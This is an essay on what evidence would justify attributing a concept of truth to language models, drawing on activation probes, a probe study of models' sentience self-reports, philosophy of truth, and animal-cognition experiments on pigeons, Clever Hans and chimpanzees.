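# Standards of Evidence for Attributing a Concept of Truth to AI Systems

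## What it would mean for an AI system to have a concept of truth

A creature or system with a concept of truth can treat a statement as true or false, and can distinguish whether the statement is true from whether anyone believes it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether animals have concepts and what evidence could settle the question. The same questions now arise for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers have found patterns of activity inside these models that differ between true and false sentences.

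Suppose a researcher gives a model the sentences "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", one at a time, and records the numbers the model computes while processing each. The researcher then feeds only these numbers into a small separate program, which they have already fitted on other sentences, some true and some false. The program gives the sentence about France a high score and the sentence about Japan a low one.

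The model's internal activity differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and over many such pairs the difference correlates with truth. But truth in these pairs also correlates with how often people write a sentence and how widely they believe it. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan", and nearly everyone believes it. The result is therefore equally consistent with a model that has a concept of truth and one that internally represents only how familiar the wording is.

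### How a language model processes a sentence

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts what comes next in a text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" includes information from "New". A small neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

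These lists of numbers at each layer are the model's activations. In real models, each list has thousands of entries. The prediction depends only on the final token's list at the last layer, so any earlier information that affects the prediction has to reach that list. This is a good reason to look for a sign of truth at the end of a sentence.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages in which models acquire their abilities. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model, which answers users, by training it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

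A model trained to predict text might also track truth, because this helps it predict text. Some critics conclude that such a model can only predict text, since predicting text is a different goal from tracking truth. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein draw a comparison with natural selection, which favours reproduction but still produced humans who track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. The training goal alone doesn't establish whether any model tracks truth.

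### Reading activations and changing them

The small program in the Paris example is a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A common kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation list by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

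score = σ(α + β · a)

Here *a* is the list of activations, β is the list of weights, α is the constant, and σ is the squeezing function. Fitting the probe means choosing α and β so that true sentences in the training set score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

The weights β define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate. Researchers can also find a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number separates true from false. Herrmann and Levinstein use a similar two-dimensional picture to warn that true and false sentences can separate neatly along a direction that corresponds to some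 other property.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false statements 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

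A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers check for this by steering, which means shifting the activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. For example, they might shift the activations for "Paris is in Japan" in the direction the probe associates with true statements, and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" when a user asks if the sentence is true.

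For Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If flies trigger a neural state in a frog, and bees sometimes trigger it too, then on a theory that looks only at causes, the state correctly represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never make a mistake. Responding to a bee is a mistake because the state has the function of detecting flies, which it got from a history of selection. In a language model, that history would have to come from training.

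If a model's internal marker of truth can be wrong, it will mark some false sentences as true, so a probe recovers what the model takes to be true rather than what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and treat such a marker as a candidate for belief. They require it to be accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing output. Unless having a belief already requires a concept of truth, it seems a system could meet all four conditions and still lack that concept, just as a dog might believe there is food in the bowl without thinking about whether its beliefs are true.

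### Sorting things and having a concept of them

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguished recognising a thing from recognising it *as* that kind of thing, and the same distinction applies to the Paris case. They discuss a 1976 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and colleagues showed pigeons photographs and found that the birds pecked differently depending on whether a picture contained a tree, even when the other pictures included near misses such as celery or a vine on a wall. Allen and Hauser disagreed with the many writers who took this to show that pigeons have a concept of a tree. A person with no idea what a distributor does can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of car-engine parts by shape alone, and so can recognise distributors without recognising them *as* distributors.

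In Allen and Hauser's best example, worker ants of one species carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which looks like a response to death. But the ants are responding to oleic acid, and they will also carry out a living nestmate that an experimenter has daubed with it. The acid and death go together in the ants' normal surroundings, so they usually remove the right nestmates. People rely on cues too, but they can change what they count as evidence. Since the arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, they no longer treat a missing pulse as proof of death. Allen and Hauser therefore proposed looking for the ability to use information from varied cues across a range of situations, and the ability to revise what counts as evidence. A language model could similarly be responding to familiar wording, which often accompanies truth, rather than to truth itself.

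Colin Allen later sharpened the idea in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), proposing that it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an organism that systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own sorting errors, and can learn from those errors to sort better. Allen explicitly offered these criteria as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition of having one. Similarly, a victim's blood on someone's socks is good grounds for suspecting murder, although a murderer need not have bloody socks. Parellada replies in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds* (2021) that a rule for when to attribute concepts is already a proposal about what an animal concept is. That seems right, so anyone who applies Allen's criteria to machines also relies on a view about concepts.

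The signs that a person recognizes mistakes and learns from them don't carry over smoothly to AI systems. A chat model can output "I made a mistake" because similar sentences are common in its training text, so this output is weak evidence that the model detected an error. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, each new conversation starts with the model in the same state, so unless its developers train it further, it can learn from an error only until the conversation ends.

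In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels propose criteria meant to avoid both denying animals all concepts and granting them too easily. An animal with a concept of red should be able to classify a red object in another way, such as by its shape, and its category of red should belong to a small network that includes other colours. In such a network for truth, the most closely related concepts would be falsehood, belief and evidence.

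### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson set a much more demanding standard in "Rational Animals" (1982), arguing that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. His argument rests on the experience of error. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised. For Davidson, this surprise involves both a change of belief and the thought that the earlier belief was false. To have that thought, a person must grasp the contrast between what they believe and what is the case, and this contrast is the concept of objective truth. Davidson held that anything with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

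To explain why language is necessary, Davidson used an analogy with surveying. A person can work out how far away an object is by sighting it from two places, but not if they are bolted to one spot. Similarly, two creatures that respond to the same object and communicate about it each have a second viewpoint, so they can think of the object as independent of either of them. Davidson called this triangulation, and admitted he had no proof that it is the only way to reach the idea of objective truth.

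Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that the argument asks too much of infants and animals, and that it works only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning partway through. Suppose that having the concept means understanding that someone else has a false belief, which psychologists test in children. Most children pass the standard tests at about four, yet two- and three-year-olds say they think the ball is under the bed, and nobody seriously doubts that they have beliefs. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false belief much earlier, but that would defend Davidson's first step only in a way that refutes his second, since those infants don't yet have language.

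The phrase could instead mean only a sense that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Surprise should then be enough to show it, and infants show surprise before they can speak. In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments, five-month-olds watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other, and looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. Roskies counts this as surprise at a mismatch between the world and the infant's representation of it. A defender of Davidson could answer that long looking shows only that the infant was startled, which Davidson distinguished from surprise. Roskies's reply is therefore stronger for three-year-olds than for infants.

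Davidson denied that animals have beliefs because they lack language, which language models have. But he also required triangulation, in which two creatures perceive and respond to the same object. A model trained only on text perceives no such object, so fluent output alone would probably not have convinced him that a model has beliefs. On his view, any model with beliefs also has a concept of truth, whereas Roskies's view allows a model to have beliefs without one. Both nevertheless hold that grasping objective truth involves distinguishing how things are from how someone takes them to be.

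### What is special about truth

True sentences have no common mark, unlike trees, which look roughly alike, or dead ants, which smell alike. "Paris is in France" and "seven is a prime number" share nothing obvious apart from being true. But philosophers can state a schema that covers them all: "p" is true if and only if p. For example, "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.

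Deflationists hold that truth is not a substantial property and that this schema is the key to how people use the concept. On their view, a language model might acquire the concept easily, since moving between "p" and "'p' is true" is a verbal skill. The philosopher Huw Price thinks this account leaves something out. He distinguishes three ways an assertion can go wrong. If someone tells a visitor that the museum is open but believes it is closed, the assertion is insincere. If the speaker believes it is open but has no grounds for thinking so, the assertion is unjustified. If the speaker checked the museum's website that morning, but a burst pipe has since closed the building, the assertion is sincere and well grounded but still incorrect.

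In "Truth as Convenient Friction", Price argued that this last standard is what gives disagreement its point. If two people held each other only to sincerity and good grounds, they could contradict each other without either being at fault. Like Davidson, Price ties truth to interactions between speakers, and Price (2026) says that work by Yvonne Huetter-Almerigi prompted him to explore the link with triangulation. *Deflationism and the Normativity of Truth* (1998) defends deflationism against Price. One point in its favour is that the disputed standard can be stated without the word "true": if p is not the case, it is incorrect to assert that p. Whichever side is right, a competent speaker treats a false assertion as a mistake even when it was honest and well supported, and a model with a concept of truth should do the same.

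### Three claims about a model

The weakest conclusion someone might draw from the Paris case is that a probe can recover truth values from the model's activations (the information claim). A high AUROC on sentences outside the probe's training set is enough to support this claim for the kind of sentences tested. The claim can be true even if the probe relies on a property that merely accompanies truth, and even if the model never uses the recovered information.

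The general representation claim is that the model has and uses one internal marker of truth that holds across subjects and sentence forms. A direction found with sentences about cities would also have to distinguish true from false statements when the statements are about arithmetic or are negated, and steering along it would have to change the model's output in the expected way.

The strongest claim, the concept claim, is that the model also distinguishes between a statement being true and its being believed, likely or accepted. It combines Davidson's contrast between belief and fact with Price's idea that an honest, well-supported statement can still be wrong. It doesn't require perception, surprise or conscious thought, so a critic who follows Davidson closely will find it too lenient.

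### Truth probes and the question of machine sentience

A study of what models output about their own sentience, meaning their capacity for subjective experience, shows how much these distinctions matter. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families 51 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and about language models in general. One model, Qwen3-32b, gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.98 for humans and 0.16 for itself. To check whether such denials were lies, they trained three kinds of truth probe on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises.

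A model is about to give the right answer on easy questions, so a probe trained on them might learn only to predict the output. Kaiser and Enderby therefore added copies of the training questions with an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", so that the probes had to find the correct answer even when the output would differ from it. They tried the same instructions on the sentience questions. When instructed to always answer "Yes", Qwen3-32b almost always did. On the claims that the model is sentient, the weighted-sum probe's score stayed below 0.35. The score of a probe built from the difference between averages rose from about 0.15 to 0.77, largely following the output, and the third kind of probe also shifted strongly. Kaiser and Enderby judged the weighted-sum probe the most reliable and concluded that they had no clear evidence that the denials of sentience were untruthful.

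These results support the information claim, at least for that probe, which was almost perfectly accurate on known-answer questions outside its training set. They also give some support for generality, since the probe's average score for Qwen3-32b's own sentience fell only from 0.09 to 0.08 when Kaiser and Enderby trained it instead on questions about topics such as cities and animals. There is no evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Kaiser and Enderby say the use condition appears to be met because the probe stayed stable when the model was instructed to answer falsely. But the output changed in those runs while the probe's score mostly did not, so whatever the probe detects was not determining the output. They did no steering, which would have been the relevant test.

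Kaiser and Enderby's results do not support the claim that the model has a concept of truth. They kept only training questions that the model already tended to answer correctly, and most of these answers are uncontroversial. A probe that had learned to detect "the answer this model treats as standard" would therefore have passed the same checks. If post-training had made denial of sentience the standard answer, such a probe would also have given low scores to claims of sentience. Results from questions about the senses suggest that this is a real concern. GPT-OSS-20b, which processes only text, gave an average probability of 0.71 to having capacities such as touch and smell, and the probe's average was also 0.71. Written-out reasoning suggests that models sometimes took "you" to mean the user, and the probe followed the model's answers even when they reflected this misreading.

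By contrast, Berg and colleagues had found in 2025 that a Llama model became more likely to claim consciousness when they suppressed internal features they associated with deception and role-play. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that those features may track compliance with post-training rather than untruthfulness itself, though the same doubt applies to their own probe.

Even a perfect probe of this sort would address only the first of Price's standards, sincerity. Kaiser and Enderby recognise this when they write that a model can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still lack accurate knowledge of itself. This point is hard to reconcile with their opening statement that the denials and the probe results together are evidence against sentience. To be such evidence, a model's denials would have to be reliable as well as sincere, and the probes did not test their reliability.

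## Pigeons and the concept of sameness: the transfer test

Two identical apples are the same as each other, and so are two identical ducks, though the apples share no colour or shape with the ducks. Sameness is like truth, and unlike the concept of a tree, in that its instances need not look alike. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) calls a concept abstract if it is a rule about how things relate and an animal can apply it to things it has never seen. Researchers have looked for the concept of sameness in pigeons, monkeys, parrots and many other animals, and have often found that an animal could give the right answers without having the concept. They check for this with a transfer test, which compares an animal's accuracy on the training items with its accuracy on new ones.

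### Two tasks, and how to pass them without the concept

In a matching-to-sample task, a pigeon might see a picture of an apple on a screen. After it pecks this picture, called the sample, two more pictures appear, one of an apple and one of a bunch of grapes. The pigeon gets food only if it pecks the apple.

In a same/different task, the bird judges a single pair. *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Goodman, 2011) describes a version in which the bird pecks an upper picture 20 times, and then a second picture and a white rectangle appear below. To get food, the bird must peck the lower picture if the two pictures are identical and the rectangle if they differ. The psychologist David Premack argued in 1976 that an animal must give arbitrary responses to "same" and "different" to provide strong evidence that it has the concept. A bird doing the matching task can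 simply look for whatever resembles the sample.

With few pictures, a bird can also pass either task from memory. Pictures of an apple, a duck and a bunch of grapes allow only 12 matching displays, because there are three possible samples, two possible wrong answers for each, and two positions for the right answer. The bird could memorise where to peck in each of the 12. Or it could learn one rule per picture, such as "if the sample is an apple, choose the apple", but it would then have no rule for a new picture, such as a shoe.

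In 1967 Farrer trained chimpanzees on a matching task until they chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Control conditions then revealed that they had learned separate rules for particular displays instead of a general rule of matching, as *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (2025) recounts. This can happen whenever a particular set of choices always has the same right answer, because the animal doesn't need to look at the sample. An experimenter can test for this by leaving the sample out and seeing whether the animal still chooses "correctly".

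In *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies* (1997), Anthony Wright reported a way to tell the possible strategies apart. He trained pigeons on six of the 12 displays with the apple, duck and grapes, then tested them on the other six, which had the same pictures in new arrangements, and on entirely new pictures. A bird that had memorised displays should fail both tests. A bird with one rule per picture should pass only the test with new arrangements, and a bird with the concept should pass both.

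Wright also varied how many times the birds had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Those that pecked it once or not at all had memorised whole displays. Those that pecked it 20 times were as accurate with new pictures as with the only three they had trained with. All the birds were of one species and had trained with the same pictures, so what they learned depended on a detail of the procedure that an experimenter could easily have overlooked.

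### What a transfer test has to show

Katz and colleagues set three requirements for a convincing test. First, the test pictures must be new and unlike the training pictures, and no trial should combine a new picture with a familiar one, because the animal might use the familiar one to choose the right response. Second, each test picture should appear only once, since animals can learn the right response to a repeated picture within a few trials. The third and most demanding requirement is that animals must be as accurate on new pictures as on the training pictures.

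They are so strict because a score above chance on new pictures doesn't by itself show that an animal has the concept. In their example, an animal scores 90% on training pictures and 70% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. It might apply the concept on half of the new trials and guess on the rest, which gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. But it might also lack the concept and score 70% because some of the new pictures happen to resemble old ones.

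A low score is also hard to interpret, because pigeons tend to be afraid of new things. As Zentall points out in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021), a bird may do badly on new pictures because their novelty disrupts it. One way to avoid this problem is to test with familiar items in unfamiliar combinations. *Sameness May Be a Natural Concept That Does Not Require Learning* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to choose either the colour that matched a sample or the colour that didn't. The experimenters then replaced one of the two choices with a familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. The birds' choices suggested that in both tasks they were locating the matching colour, then either choosing or avoiding it. If so, some of the earlier failures reflect pigeons' fear of new things more than the lack of a concept of sameness.

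### More training pictures, better transfer

For a long time pigeons seemed unable to learn sameness from pairs of pictures. Young and Wasserman's *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays* describes a 1983 experiment in which Wright and colleagues trained pigeons with 210 pictures for nearly 20,000 trials. The pigeons scored over 80% on familiar pictures and 62% on new ones. Two rhesus monkeys in the same study transferred almost perfectly, and Wright's group suggested that monkeys, but not pigeons, might be able to learn the concept.

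Jeffrey Katz and Wright later tested whether the number of training pictures was responsible. They started pigeons on the same/different task with eight pictures, which make eight identical pairs and 56 nonidentical ones. Once a bird was accurate enough, it had six test sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 new ones. Katz and Wright then repeatedly doubled the training set until it reached 1,024 pictures, and ran a new transfer test at every size except 16.

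Goodman reports that the pigeons showed no transfer after training with eight or 32 pictures. With 64 and 128, they did better than chance on new pictures but worse than on familiar ones. With 256, they were as accurate on new pictures as on familiar ones. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys, which took nearly the same test, reached that level by 128.

Bodily and colleagues (2008) found a similar result with matching. They increased the training set from three pictures to 768, and their pigeons, which at first scored at chance on new pictures, reached full transfer when the set had 384. *Position* describes this as a switch from memorising to following a rule, though the scores rose gradually.

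Other birds have since taken the same/different test. Magpies reached full transfer at 128 pictures, the same number as the monkeys, according to *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept*. Clark's nutcrackers, also corvids, showed partial transfer after training with only eight. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that their accuracy on new pictures then rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the number of training pictures. Wright, Kelly and Katz (2021), in *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds*, reviewed the results for two primate and three bird species and found that all eventually became highly accurate on new pictures.

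The larger sets may have helped because they made the pairs harder to memorise. Eight pictures make 64 ordered pairs, and 256 make 65,536. But birds with larger sets had also practised more and taken more tests. Katz and Wright therefore kept one group of pigeons on the original eight pictures and gave them the same transfer tests at the same points in training. Another group stayed on eight pictures and took a single test at the end. Neither group transferred, so practice and testing can't explain the improvement.

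A different worry is that the 256 pictures are so varied that almost any new picture resembles one of them. Katz and colleagues answer that the animals' accuracy on new pictures had little or no correlation with people's judgments of how similar those pictures were to the training set. That is reasonable evidence, but, as they acknowledge, it depends on animals and people finding the same pictures similar.

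These experiments make partial transfer more useful than it looks in the 70% example. A single intermediate score is ambiguous, but if the birds were gradually coming to rely on a rule, we would expect their scores to climb towards the training level as examples were added. An experimenter who stopped at 32 pictures would have concluded that pigeons can't learn the concept. If a truth probe trained on only one subject fails on new ones, its training may likewise have included too few kinds of example.

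### Sixteen icons and the entropy account

In the 1990s Michael Young and Edward Wasserman found that pigeons learn much faster when there is more on the screen. In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, each display had 16 computer icons scattered over a five-by-five grid, either all identical or all different. Four pigeons learned to peck a green button for one type of display and a red button for the other. After 4,800 trials they were right 93% of the time, and 79% of the time with 16 icons they had never seen.

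By the strict standard this is only partial transfer, but it is well above chance. Young and Wasserman then showed the birds mixed displays, such as two icons with eight copies each, or 14 copies of one icon and two odd ones. The more varied the display, the more often the birds chose "different", with no sharp boundary between displays whose icons were all the same and displays with at least one exception. Without the results from the mixed displays, it would be natural to conclude that the birds had more or less grasped "same" and "different".

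The birds might have been responding to the number of kinds of icon. To check, Young and Wasserman used exactly four kinds in every display and changed only the proportions, from 13 copies of one icon and one copy each of three others to four copies of each. The proportions still affected the birds' choices. It seemed that the birds were responding to a display's overall variety, which Young and Wasserman measured with a quantity from information theory called entropy:

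H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the display that consists of icon i, and the sum runs over all the kinds of icon present. The result is in bits. The three most important cases are easy to work out:

- Sixteen identical icons: there is one kind, with p = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits.
- Sixteen different icons: each has p = 1/16, and log₂ (1/16) = −4. The entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits.
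- Two different icons: each has p = 1/2, and log₂ (1/2) = −1. The entropy is 2 × (1/2) × 1 = 1 bit.

The formula also distinguishes between displays with four kinds of icon. A display with thirteen copies of one icon and one copy of each of the others has an entropy of about 1 bit, while a display with four copies of each has 2 bits. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that, over three experiments, entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in the birds' choices across types of mixed display. The number of kinds of icon accounted for 70%, and the number of copies of the most common icon for 60%.

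The usual transfer test doesn't distinguish a bird that responds to entropy from a bird with the concept of sameness. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits whether or not the bird has seen them before, so both birds would pass.

Testing pigeons on displays with fewer icons can show whether they have a concept of sameness or have only learned to distinguish levels of entropy. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits however many there are, but the entropy of different icons falls with their number, from 3 bits for eight to 2 bits for four and 1 bit for two. A bird with the concept should treat two different icons as different, but a bird that has only learned to separate 0 bits from 4 should treat them as the same, because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4.

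Young, Wasserman and Garner ran this test in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination* (1997). With fewer icons, the pigeons stayed just as accurate on "same" displays but got worse on "different" ones. When shown just two different icons, they consistently chose "same". This would be a strange mistake for an animal that had learned what "different" means, but the entropy account predicts it.

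So the pigeons had learned to respond to variety, and they did the same with new icons. Young and Wasserman could see this only by changing the format of the display so that variety and difference no longer occurred together. A truth probe that responds to how often people write a sentence could pass a test on new subjects in the same way, if the true sentences about those subjects are also the more common ones.

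People are also sensitive to entropy. Young and Wasserman report in their *Conclusions* that 80% of the people who learned the 16-icon task chose "different" for nearly every display with any variety at all. The other 20% responded by degrees, as the pigeons did. But when the task was to separate low-variety displays from high-variety ones, so that "all the same" was no longer a useful category, people's choices followed entropy closely. People have the concept of sameness, so responding by degrees on one task can't by itself show that an animal lacks it. The stronger evidence that the pigeons lack it is that they chose "same" for two different icons.

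### What entropy does not explain

Robert Cook and colleagues trained pigeons with displays of several hundred small elements. In a "same" display all the elements were identical, and in a "different" display a patch of other elements interrupted the background. The pigeons learned to tell the two kinds of display apart with little trouble. The "different" displays had an entropy of slightly less than 1 bit, so birds that relied on entropy should have found the task at least as hard as telling two different icons from two identical ones, which Young and Wasserman's pigeons found very difficult.

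Young and Wasserman accept that these birds had probably learned to look for an odd region instead. Another experiment by Cook's group supports this. When the number of positions in the display fell from six to four to three, the pigeons' accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.3% to 74.7%, presumably because an odd item stands out less among fewer others. Pigeons therefore have at least two ways to succeed with crowded displays, and neither requires a grasp of sameness. Katz and colleagues conclude that a proper test must use pairs, since a pair has no background for one item to stand out from.

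Entropy poorly explains the results of the experiments with growing training sets, where the birds saw only pairs. A pair of pictures has an entropy of 0 bits if they match and 1 bit if they differ, whether the pictures are new or old. If the pigeons had been responding to entropy from the beginning, they should have transferred after training with eight pictures, and they didn't. They may still have learned to tell 0 bits from 1 by the time they had trained with 256 pictures. But for a pair, that just means telling whether the two pictures match, so entropy is no longer a simpler alternative to the relation itself.

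Goodman showed that pigeons can also use this ability flexibly. Four birds with long experience of the same/different task had to learn it in reverse, pecking the rectangle when the pictures matched and the lower picture when they differed. The rule then switched back and forth, for 12 reversals in all. Afterwards, the birds were as accurate on new pictures as on familiar ones. They had evidently learned something about the pairs that they could connect to either response, which is close to what Premack wanted to see.

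It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond judging a pair. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) gave chimpanzees a harder task, in which the sample was itself a pair. If the sample objects were identical, the chimpanzee had to choose a pair of identical objects over a pair of different ones, and if they differed, it had to do the reverse. None of the sample objects appeared among the choices. The chimpanzees learned to do this, which looks like matching one relation to another. But any pair of identical objects has an entropy of 0 bits and any pair of different objects has an entropy of 1 bit, so a chimpanzee could succeed by matching degrees of variety. Song and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus dependent emergence of understanding the same different concept in budgerigars*, note a similar dispute over whether crows, parrots and primates solve such problems with a lower-level perceptual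 rule.

A change of format could help here too. An experimenter could train an animal on pairs, then show it 16 icons, 15 of them identical and one odd. The entropy of this display is about 0.34 bits, closer to that of an identical pair than to that of a different one, so an animal that relies on variety should choose "same". Most people would choose "different". An animal that also chose "different" might have noticed only the odd icon, so the experimenter would also need displays in which nothing stands out, such as eight copies each of two icons.

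## Chimpanzees and seeing: control conditions and killjoy explanations

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed to understand arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolmaster named Wilhelm von Osten, would ask him to add two numbers, and Hans would tap out the answer with his hoof. Von Osten was not cheating. Hans also gave strangers the right answers when von Osten was away, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trick.

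The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't. For example, a questioner might hold up a numbered card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and nearly always wrong when they didn't. Pfungst worked out that people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then unknowingly raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping at this movement.

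As long as the questioner knew the answer, Hans could have passed a transfer test with sums he had never heard before, so testing him on more arithmetic would never have exposed him. Pfungst created a control condition, a version of the test in which the competing explanations predict different results, by using questioners who did not know the answer. Hans would still succeed if he was doing arithmetic, but would fail if he was watching the questioner.

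Researchers have found it much harder to devise such a condition for testing whether chimpanzees understand that others see and know things. A chimpanzee might understand this, or it might only track where others look and what they do next. The dispute bears on truth because, to understand that a rival is wrong about where the food is, an animal must distinguish, at least in that case, what is so from what the rival believes.

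### Early tests with human trainers

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, which many researchers now call mindreading. *Animal mindreading* (2014), by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, reviews the experiments that followed. In one of them, a chimpanzee saw someone put food in one of two containers out of its reach. A trainer then came in and searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green shared the food, and one dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the empty container when the trainer wore white. They may have been trying to deceive the trainer, or they may have learned only that pointing to the empty container brought a reward when the trainer wore white.

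Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tried to rule out such cues in 1990. One trainer, the Knower, watched someone put food under one of four cups while a second trainer, the Guesser, was out of the room. Each then pointed to a cup. The trainers swapped roles at random, so their appearance didn't show which was the Knower, and two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower's advice. But the chimpanzees could have been choosing whoever had stayed in the room. Povinelli's group therefore ran a transfer test in which both trainers stayed but the Guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees chose the Knower's cup more often than the Guesser's. In the first five, however, they did no better than chance, so they had probably learned a new cue, the bag, during the test. Katz and colleagues' rule that each test picture should appear only once guards against this kind of learning.

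### Competition for food

Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that these tasks were strange to chimpanzees, which normally compete for food and seldom get advice about where to find it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), they put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on either side of a third room that contained two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not the subordinate, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both animals could see.

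A subordinate might do this by waiting to see where the dominant went. Hare and colleagues therefore gave subordinates a small head start. On some trials they also closed the dominant's door, so that the subordinate couldn't watch the dominant before choosing.

In a second study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello varied what the dominant had seen earlier. They always put the food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers, where the dominant couldn't see it from its own room. In the "uninformed" condition, they kept the dominant's door closed while they hid the food. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant watched them hide it, but they then closed its door and moved the food behind the other barrier. Each condition had a matching control in which the dominant watched everything. The subordinate always watched everything, and in all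 four conditions it saw the same two barriers and closed door when it had to choose.

Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed than in the matching control, and none got less. The results were the same for misinformed dominants. Performance didn't change over four sessions, so the subordinates probably weren't learning a cue during the experiment. Simple intimidation by a dominant that had watched the hiding can't explain the results either, because misinformed dominants had watched it too.

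In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched them hide the food with one that hadn't. Seven of eight subordinates got more food against the newcomer, and none got less. But when there were two pieces of food, and the dominant had seen the researchers hide only one, subordinates showed no clear preference for the other. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, which may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

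Heyes also objects that how much food the subordinate gets depends partly on the dominant, which may reach the food faster if it knows where the food is. A better measure is whether the subordinate left its own room, since it had to decide this before the dominant was released. Subordinates stayed in their rooms significantly more often when the dominant had seen the food being hidden than when it was uninformed. The difference between trials with misinformed dominants and their control trials fell just short of significance.

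*Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) describes eight experiments based on the 2000 study. Subordinate chimpanzees again obtained more hidden food than visible food, but they did not consistently choose the hidden food. However, according to *Vicarious representation*, which proposes a new theory of social cognition, the disputed result has since held up in a replication with sufficient controls. The behaviour is therefore probably real, and the dispute is mainly about how to explain it.

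### The same behaviour without a concept of seeing

In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that even perfect results from these experiments wouldn't show that chimpanzees understand seeing. A chimpanzee doesn't need to treat each bristling, tight-lipped rival as a new case. It can form a general category of threat display and learn that a charge often follows. It could equally form a category for a rival that was present and facing the food, and learn that such rivals usually go for it. Each of Hare's results then has two explanations:

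| What the subordinate observed | Explanation with a concept of knowing | Explanation with a rule about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant faced the food as someone hid it | It saw the food, so it knows where the food is and will go there | It faced the food, so it will go there |
| Someone moved the food while the dominant's door was closed | It didn't see the move, so it doesn't know the new place and is less likely to go there | It wasn't facing the food in its new place, so it is less likely to go there |
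| A new dominant replaced the one that had watched | The newcomer saw nothing, so it doesn't know and is less likely to go for the food | The newcomer wasn't there, so it is less likely to go for the food |

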